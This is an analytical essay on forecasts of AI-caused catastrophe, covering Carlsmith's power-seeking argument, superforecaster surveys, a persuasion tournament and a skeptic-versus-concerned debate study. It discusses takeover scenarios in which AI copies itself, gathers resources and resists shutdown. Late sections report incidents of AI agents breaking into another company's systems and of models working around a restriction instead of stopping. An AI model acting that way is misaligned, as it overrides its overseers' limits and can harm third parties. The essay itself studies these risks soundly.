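Unlike the other estimates, the 40% for Catastrophe depends partly on value judgements. Some of the question is factual, such as whether the AI systems would kill people or keep them comfortable. If everyone lived well but permanently lost any say over the future, whether humanity had lost most of its potential would depend on how much self-government matters and on whether a civilisation run by AI could be as valuable as one run by people.

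Carlsmith considers this step substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics, and is less willing to defer to forecasters on it. That seems right, because superforecasters earn their reputation on questions whose answers people can later check, and nobody could settle this one by waiting alone.

The individual answers suggest two camps more than a shared view that the odds are a little below even. In September 2022 the median was 20% among the ten AI experts and above 95% among the non-experts. Only two of the 21 forecasters gave a figure between 21% and 74%, and both said 50%. Knowledge of AI seems unlikely to explain a split this wide, though it might change someone's view of how an AI in charge would treat people, so some of the forecasters may have understood the question differently.

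If the superforecasters' estimate for this step were Carlsmith's 95%, the product of their six estimates would rise to 0.5% and the gap would shrink from 25-fold to about tenfold. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the Disempowerment step.

### Multiplied totals and stated totals

The final medians multiply to 0.2%, but the group's stated total was 1%. People might take this gap as evidence that breaking an argument into steps lowers estimates, the worry behind the multiple-stage fallacy. Good Judgment added a survey question about this, asking forecasters whether their multiplied figure differed much from the one they would have given directly.

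The September 2022 medians make that reading doubtful because they differ in the opposite direction. Their product is 0.9%, which is higher than the median stated total of 0.3%.

Multiplying the median answers to each question may not give the median of the forecasters' totals, even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people judge a two-step argument. One gives the steps 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the last gives 50% to both. The median for each step is 50%, so the medians multiply to 25%. But the three people's totals are 9%, 9% and 25%, and the median of those is 9%.

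It is therefore better to look at individuals. Most of the 21 seem to have simply multiplied their steps, since their stated totals match the products closely. These four are the clearest exceptions:

| Forecaster, September 2022 | Product of the six steps | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Expert #4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI Expert #9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert #1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert #6 | 16% | 12% |

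AI Expert #9's stated total is about 37 times the product, and AI Expert #4's is about 700 times. Ordinary inconsistency can't easily explain gaps that large. These forecasters may have counted catastrophes that don't follow the six steps, as Kokotajlo may have done, but those catastrophes would have to make up almost all of their totals.

It seems at least as likely that respondents misread the questions, forgetting the condition on each step and giving the overall chance of the event instead. AI Expert #4 answered 7% for High-impact failures, 5% for Disempowerment and 6% for Catastrophe, then stated a total of 5%. If the three answers were conditional probabilities, the total would have to be far below 5%. If they were overall probabilities, only the 6% would be inconsistent, because it should be no higher than the 5% before it.

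AI Expert #9 gave 40%, 15% and 10% as the last three answers and 15% as the total. The same explanation fits these figures fairly well.

The mistake would matter a great deal for Disempowerment. If AI Expert #4 thought there was a 7% overall chance of a trillion dollars of damage and a 5% overall chance of disempowerment, the conditional probability would be 5 divided by 7, or about 71%. The expert would then be more worried than Carlsmith about this step, although the 5% figure makes them look eight times less worried.

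Other answers also suggest confusion. Non-expert #10 gave the total as "20% or around 0%", and Non-expert #8 gave either less than 0.5% or 5% for Catastrophe. Good Judgment's original data had 0.01% for several of Non-expert #8's answers, and Carlsmith replaced those figures after reading the written review. AI Expert #10 gave two forecasts for every question, based on two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them.

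Most of the group probably did not misread the steps this way. If the May 2023 median for Disempowerment were an overall probability, multiplying it by the 40% for Catastrophe would give 2%, twice the stated total. Most of the September forecasters also stated totals that follow from treating the steps as conditional. But a few misreadings could have lowered the median, so the factor of 8 is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look.

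The stated totals don't depend on the wording of each step in the same way. By those totals, Carlsmith's 5% is five times the superforecasters' 1%, a much smaller gap than 25-fold. Five of the 21 original forecasters stated totals of 5% or more, so Carlsmith's estimate was within the superforecasters' range.

### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Responding to the results in 2023, Carlsmith said he had lowered his estimate, but not by much. He had read some of the written reviews, and their arguments had persuaded him only slightly. He was unsure how much to defer to the superforecasters' numbers without arguments he found convincing, especially on long-term questions, where they have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

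This last reason is sound, but it can't justify ignoring the result altogether, as Carlsmith himself said. If high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, low numbers must make him less worried.

Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and is 80% confident that the superforecasters' estimate will be lower. If a high result would move that person to 14%, a low one should move them to 9%, because their two possible new estimates, weighted by probability, have to average out to the old one (0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%). The low result changes their estimate less because they already expected it. Carlsmith hadn't written down a forecast beforehand, but thought he would have considered lower numbers more likely.

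He also pointed out that the written arguments might not show how well a forecaster weighs the considerations. Two people can agree on every consideration and still weigh them differently, and weighing them well may be just what makes someone a superforecaster. He treated the results as outside evidence, alongside the views of investors and academic economists, who generally weren't expecting explosive growth from AI either. He said that together these had made him somewhat more skeptical of his own view.

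Some people who work on AI risk would give the superforecasters' numbers almost no weight. They point out that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, and say that many of those they have talked to know little about the arguments. Defenders answer that the risk depends on the technology, regulation and how quickly businesses adopt AI, and that nobody has a proven record of forecasting all three. They add that the critics are partly using their own views about AI to decide whose views count.

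How much to defer to the superforecasters probably depends on the step. Their poor record on AI progress can't directly explain the gap on Timelines or Alignment difficulty, because they were more worried than Carlsmith on both. Disempowerment depends heavily on how governments and companies respond to a crisis, which is closer to the questions superforecasters are good at. But it also depends on how capable the AI is by then, and they may well be underestimating that, as they have underestimated AI progress before.

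## A forecasting tournament and its first results

Much of the evidence that superforecasters underestimate AI progress comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions, so this looks like a mistake.) Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, and the rest worked on biological risks, nuclear war, climate change or long-run risks in general.

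The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and then worked in teams. Superforecasters and experts argued with each other only in the later stages. The institute wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, so it gave prizes for good written arguments.

It's hard to reward someone for an accurate forecast about 2100, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Each person also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored better the closer they came. There is some evidence that people who do well at this also forecast well over short periods, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades.

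These are the median answers on AI. Catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
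| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and most of that gap also appears in their figures for catastrophe. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure roughly estimates how likely the group thinks it is that a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. The result is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These estimates are rough because medians don't divide exactly, but the two groups seem to disagree mainly about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people at all.

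Both of the tournament's outcomes differ from Carlsmith's. If AI systems permanently took control and left everyone alive, Carlsmith could count it as an existential catastrophe, but the tournament would count it as neither outcome. The tournament's questions also cover disasters without any misaligned power-seeking, such as a nuclear war that starts because an army trusted its AI too much.

Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, even though the superforecasters had given low estimates of the risk from AI.

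### What each side relied on

Each team summarised the reasons its members had given. According to Hadshar, the main arguments were about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any plausible way to kill so many people. In Carlsmith's terms, the dispute was mostly about Timelines and Disempowerment.

On Timelines, people with low estimates thought deep learning would need another breakthrough, and pointed out that AI enthusiasts' bold predictions had been wrong before. People with high estimates were impressed by recent progress. GPT-3, for example, could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to.

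The low forecasters relied heavily on the argument that killing everyone would be logistically difficult. Two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes that don't need the outside world. One team said an AI would have no more reason to hunt such people down than to exterminate every raccoon. Armies would also fight back while the AI was still trying to get hold of mines and chip factories. The high forecasters answered that an AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies nobody has thought of yet. It might also kill people as a side effect, for instance by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding.

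The point about remote tribes is a good argument against extinction but a poor one against Disempowerment. People control most of the planet without having tracked down every wild animal. One team argued for a lower estimate partly on the grounds that AIs interested in human affairs would probably want "to control and not destroy" us. Someone could believe that and still accept Carlsmith's first five premises.

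The teams paid less attention to how hard alignment would be. The optimists said that AI safety was a growing field and that AI could help with it, while the pessimists said that safety research was falling behind and that people might get only a few attempts at alignment. The teams also disagreed about whether people would hand critical systems over to AI. Some thought this would look too dangerous, and others thought the efficiency gains would be too tempting.

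### Four months of little persuasion

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group shifted the other's views much. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions where they couldn't soon be embarrassed by a wrong answer. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else would be.

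The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI to overtake people in the 2040s, and thinks the danger starts then, should give a low probability for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Misjudging how worried other people are is harder to explain this way, but it doesn't show that the worry itself is mistaken.

Some participants have since said that there was little debate. One recalled that only about a third of the group joined the discussion, that it was barely better than ordinary argument on the internet, and that one member held that humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. Another lost interest when nobody started a discussion in the second stage. A biology expert with little to add on AI went along with others' predictions. By the time superforecasters and experts met, people had been taking part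 for months and no longer had to post anything. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

These are the memories of a few people who chose to comment, and each saw only part of the tournament. But they make it hard to treat the result as a fair test of whether the arguments can change minds. Low effort probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because a smaller follow-up with far more discussion also produced little agreement.

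The experts weren't typical of their fields either. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% estimate for extinction is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

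Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public, people who gave odds ("one in so many") put extinction risks about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. Experienced forecasters are probably less affected, but the difference between, say, 0.03% and 0.01% still deserves little weight.

### The forecasts that can now be scored

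By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These included questions about three AI benchmarks and about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

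| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Their median date for the gold medal was 2035, ten years too late. The four misses are closer to one large miss, though, because all four results depend on language models improving faster than people expected.

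The institute also reports in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and they were closer to the truth on AI but further from it on climate, which helps explain the similar overall results. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

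The typical participant forecast much better than educated members of the public but failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant, but there was no good evidence that it beat extending the trend.

Accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no relationship with estimates of long-run risk, so the scores give no good reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse. A score for AI questions alone might show a different result, because the overall score also covers topics like the price of hydrogen. The experts' AI forecasts were closer to the outcomes than the superforecasters' were, and the experts were more worried about AI. But that comparison rests on four related questions, and people who expect dramatic change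 of every kind would show the same pattern.

Reciprocal scores give the skeptics less support than they first seemed to. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

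More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### How forecasts have moved since

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and the public. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them, with a computer-checked proof. This is consistent with the forecast, though presumably most of the 60% was for later years.

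The panel's other early forecasts have had the same problem. Todd (2026), a panel member, checked some of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panelists expected less, but the score reached 94% by September. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Overall, Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. However, most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

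In spring 2026 the panel forecast the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that beats nearly all professionals at nearly all of their non-physical tasks for no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a median date of 2050. Because that date is conditional on arrival, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It rises to about 60% by 2065.

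The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047, so they reach 40% in 2047, three years earlier than the experts. In Good Judgment's 2023 survey, superforecasters didn't reach 40% until 2070. The two sets of forecasts used different definitions and came from different people, so the 23-year shift is only a rough measure, but it is large.

A cleaner comparison uses people who answered the same question twice. The panel rated the social impact of a technology on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Both averages moved in the direction one would expect from the misses, but about three quarters of panelists changed their forecasts by less than a full level.

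Some of these questions measure agreement among panelists as much as technological progress. For AGI, panelists forecast when most of them will agree that it exists, so someone who expects the others to be slow to admit it would give a later date. The problem is worse for the first report's 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, because panelists were estimating what share of them would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. A person could answer 23% while being sure that progress won't be rapid.

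In May and June 2026, the panel made forecasts about severe outcomes. The table combines results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and includes the tournament's AI experts for comparison. Catastrophe again means that more than 10% of people die within five years.

| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
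|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel, if progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's experts are less worried than the tournament's, although AI has advanced faster than either group expected. The panel draws on a wider range of people, including economists, and probably far fewer of them came to the subject through a concern about extinction, so the difference doesn't mean that experts have become less worried.

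Both groups thought a smaller disaster was likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. That threshold is much lower than Carlsmith's trillion dollars. Still, a typical panelist expects serious accidents but doubts that they will grow into mass death. Good Judgment's superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith at roughly the same point.

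The institute has also started asking AI models for forecasts. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and a 12.3% chance by 2100, more than double the panel's figures. In July, a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, though its track record, like theirs, is on short-run questions.

### What faster progress changes

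The misses are a good reason to give Timelines a higher probability, especially for anyone whose low figure depended on deep learning stalling. But the direct effect on the total probability of catastrophe can be small. Even certainty about Timelines would raise Carlsmith's total only from about 5% to 8%. Wallace gave Timelines 10%, so certainty would raise Wallace's total by a much larger factor.

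After the tournament, the institute asked some of the participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070 and then forecast extinction again. These are the medians of those who replied, 78 superforecasters and just over 20 experts:

| Extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

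The first row covers AI-caused extinction, but the follow-up question didn't specify a cause, so part of the increase may come from other dangers. Even so, when asked to assume AGI, the superforecasters estimated only 1%, half the experts' estimate without that assumption. The gap between the groups shrank from about ninefold to sixfold. Extending the deadline by a century shrank it further, to a little over twofold, because the superforecasters tripled their estimate and the experts hardly changed theirs. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how long a disaster would take once AGI exists.

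Faster progress could still matter a lot through the later steps. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed in their written reasons that it leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt. The median expert puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, but still at only 10% in the rapid scenario, where AI matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. Panelists who accept the same fast timeline can disagree about whether early disasters would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity had died.

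None of the questions scored so far tests that. An olympiad medal shows that a system is good at mathematics, but not that it could keep control of a data centre that an army wanted to shut down. Forecasts about government action are slightly more relevant. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This quick action supports the case that governments will step in, but it didn't count for the question because the models had already been released.

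## Eight weeks of argument between skeptics and concerned experts

The 2022 tournament may have changed few minds because it involved so little real argument. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, and paid people by the hour to argue. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this second attempt, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) presents the work in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

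Eleven of the participants were skeptics: nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

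Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than Carlsmith's. It covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy running would not count.

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' mean fell slightly, so it isn't clear which way they moved as a group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so those three might have moved just as far without the study.

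Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap:

- The two sides hadn't properly engaged with each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They disagreed about matters well beyond AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The skeptics had extra reading on the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes.

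At the end, participants wrote down the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group described the skeptics' position well, writing that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for risk is mostly theoretical. The skeptics correctly listed fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on developers to be careless.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on the group's own list, that many things must go *right* for humanity to survive. This is a large omission, because that argument is the mirror image of the skeptics' own main argument. Some participants on both sides also complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

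Still, the superforecasters spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the arguments and hardly changed their minds, so it's no longer plausible that they were skeptical only because they hadn't heard the arguments before.

### Scoring a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and forecast 37 of them, nearly all with a 2030 deadline. Each person spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on each of four others.

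Call the catastrophe U and the possible crux C. Each person estimated P(U), P(C), and the probability of U if C happens. The probability of U if C does *not* happen then follows, because the two possibilities have to average out to P(U):

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

The score, called the value of information, is the amount a person expects to learn about U by finding out whether C happens:

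VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D measures how far a new estimate p is from an old estimate q. It is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

On this measure, a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts far more than one from 15% to 15.1%, which suits a study where half the participants gave tiny probabilities.

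Rosenberg and colleagues use an imaginary forecaster, Alice, as an example. She puts catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happened she would raise her estimate to 28%. So she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't happen. With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.00797 for the rise and 0.00267 for the fall, and her score is

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

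That number is hard to interpret on its own, so the study compares it with the value of learning whether the catastrophe will happen. For Alice that value would be 0.217, so the crux is about 2% as informative as learning the answer.

The concerned group's better questions typically scored 2%. For each participant's single best question, the median was about 5% among the concerned and 10% among the skeptics. Almost all of what either group wanted to know would still be unknown in 2030.

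### What would change each side's mind

The table gives the groups' median answers for six of the questions. Each median was calculated separately, so the figures in a row may not satisfy the equation above.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
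| A developer tries to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% | 30% / 18% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI risk reaches 5% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 19% |
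| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 24% |

Of the questions with a 2030 deadline, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question concerned other superforecasters, and the concerned group's concerned five alignment researchers, including Soares, Nanda and Shah. The typical skeptic wouldn't react at all if those researchers became less worried. One skeptic, whom the study calls Gus, had not been persuaded by them so far and so saw no clear reason to follow if they changed their minds.

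Participants seem to have meant that if people they trust changed their minds, something important must have happened, not that they would copy their friends. If so, the best crux on each side is partly a placeholder for evidence that nobody could name.

Some events would also make some people more worried about AI and others less. One longer-range question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. If it did, ten people across both groups would become more worried, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change their estimates. Vincent, from the concerned group, thought that economically useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common, and put the risk at 60% with such growth and 14% without it. Stella, from the same group, put it at 1% with such growth and 20% without, reasoning that the question counted only production under human control,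 so growth that fast would mean people had learned to control very powerful AI.

OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 seems to meet the condition in the mathematics question. The skeptics had thought this outcome twice as likely as the concerned experts did. By both groups' own account, it should barely change their views of the risk. Both also said they would learn nothing from US growth averaging 4% a year or from a law requiring AI systems to be tested before release.

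Any single cell of the table is weak evidence. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size, its median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it did was 37%. In the version that got an hour, the median was 17%, so the same event raised the group's estimate of catastrophe in one version and lowered it in the other. With eleven people in each group, much of the ranking of questions is also noise.

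### Why no single question could close the gap

A skeptic who gives AI catastrophe a 0.12% chance expects it in 12 of 10,000 possible futures. If the skeptic gives some other event a 10% chance, that event happens in 1,000 of those futures. At most 12 of those 1,000 include a catastrophe, so seeing the event can raise the skeptic's estimate to no more than 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%.

An event that would raise the median skeptic's estimate to 20% could happen in no more than 60 of the 10,000 futures, so the skeptic must be at least 99.4% sure it won't happen.

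This arithmetic led one skeptic to revise a forecast during the project. On a call, the skeptic asked how likely the next seven years were to change the forecast, and suggested maybe 50%, almost certainly upwards. It then became obvious that the forecast was already too low, and the skeptic raised it tenfold, to 0.00001%.

The same logic limits how much two people can expect to converge. Rosenberg and colleagues scored all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant. The question about AI copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown did the most to reduce disagreement. The median pair on that question was Blake, a skeptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%.

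| | Chance of a yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake start 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael would react much more strongly than Blake. A no would narrow it to about 19. Weighting those two gaps by Yael's odds gives an average of 22.7, the same as at the start. Weighting them by Blake's odds gives 20.9. The study combines the odds into a 22% chance of a yes, which gives an average of 21.7, one point less than the starting gap. On the study's logarithmic measure, the reduction is about 5%.

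All of the expected convergence therefore arises because Blake thinks the demonstration is less likely than Yael does. It occurs when the demonstration doesn't happen and Yael becomes a little less worried, not when Blake sees the evidence and becomes alarmed.

A much better crux is possible in principle. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they would almost entirely agree. For the typical pair in the study, nothing on the list would have resolved nearly as much of the disagreement.

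### The demonstration the skeptics asked for

The skeptics said that arguments alone were unlikely to persuade them but that seeing AI behave dangerously might. Their test case has quite demanding terms. By the end of 2030, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (and was then called ARC Evals), or a similar project, must conclude that leading models can do all of the following:

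- make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help
- gather the resources they need to run and copy themselves
- resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment

The models have to show these abilities in real conditions or a close simulation.

Nine of the eleven skeptics would be more worried if the answer were yes, and the other two wouldn't change their estimates. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, fearing a computer virus as capable as a person. The size of the typical change is less certain, because the median skeptic's estimate after a yes was 1% in the hour-long version of the question but 0.25% in the ten-minute version.

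The concerned group was less united. Eight members would be more worried after a yes, and three would be less worried. One of the three, Ume, would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a misaligned system clever enough to do all this would probably hide it, so a system that showed testers its abilities would most likely be aligned. Others thought a yes would at least mean that evaluators were catching problems in time.

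In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

These incidents don't appear to meet the question's conditions. Breaking into computers is one way of gathering resources, but a yes also requires a finding that models can copy themselves and resist shutdown in the wild. The incidents do go further than the question in one respect, because nobody had asked these systems to do what they did. Blake had objected that evaluators might get a yes by pushing a model to do such things in a test, and would have given a far lower probability to a model doing them unprompted.

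They come closer to meeting part of the criteria for another question, about whether a developer will try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power. The study's list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking and getting around a developer's limits. But the developer must then try to disable or destroy the system, and restricting its internet access during tests, as Anthropic did, probably isn't enough.

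For Carlsmith's argument, the incidents are most informative about Alignment difficulty. His example of power-seeking was a system that hacks into other computers to help with its work, and two leading developers have now had systems do something similar. These incidents should worry anyone who, like Garfinkel, hoped that training would easily remove visible power-seeking, though they don't show that better training couldn't remove it.

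The incidents are weaker evidence for High-impact failures, since Anthropic called the impact of its cases minimal and Carlsmith's threshold is a trillion dollars. They fit the hopeful view that small accidents will come before large ones, but that view also depends on people learning from the small ones. They are very little evidence about Disempowerment, because getting into a computer system doesn't show that an AI could hold on to power while governments tried to take it back.

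Blake discussed almost this situation with a moderator in 2023, saying that a limited case of AI causing real harm would raise Blake's estimate only slightly, and might even lower the risk by alarming people. Harm that continued or got worse would raise the estimate more. Rosenberg and colleagues use aliases for all the participants, so it would be hard to match anyone who has publicly changed their mind since the incidents to their 2023 forecasts.

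### Agreement about powerful AI, and a 405-year gap

The skeptics put the probability of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned experts put it at 88%. Powerful AI here means AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Because the groups nearly agree over such a long period, a dispute about whether such AI is possible can explain very little of their disagreement about catastrophe.

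The two groups disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

The groups also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale (the median country was at about 5.7).

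| At least one of these outcomes, because of AI | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome eventually at about 30%, and the concerned experts put it at 40%. This is real agreement, and several skeptics said they found even a 1% risk alarming. But nobody has a track record of forecasting centuries ahead, and these figures count a miserable surveillance state the same as extinction. On whether AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100, the median forecasts were still 0.02% for the skeptics and 12% for the concerned experts.

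The two sides' dates differed partly because they disagreed about how quickly AI would pull far ahead of people. The skeptics thought a long tail of jobs would still need humans, as has happened with driving, and that robots would lag behind software. Kim argued that books, trucks and computer chips all helped people make more of the same without causing explosive growth, and that AI companies could already hire many more researchers if a lack of brainpower were holding them back. Xander replied that good researchers take years to find and train, while a company could copy an AI researcher cheaply as soon as it had one. Kim wasn't convinced, because Google has plenty of money and still chooses not to hire more people.

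The two groups also disagreed about AI goals. Skeptics thought only a small share of the goals an AI might have would involve getting rid of people. The concerned experts answered that an AI needn't care about people either way to kill them, because it might use up what they need to live. Stella added that even if most systems had modest goals, somebody would eventually build one with unlimited goals, and the modest systems might not be able to stop it.

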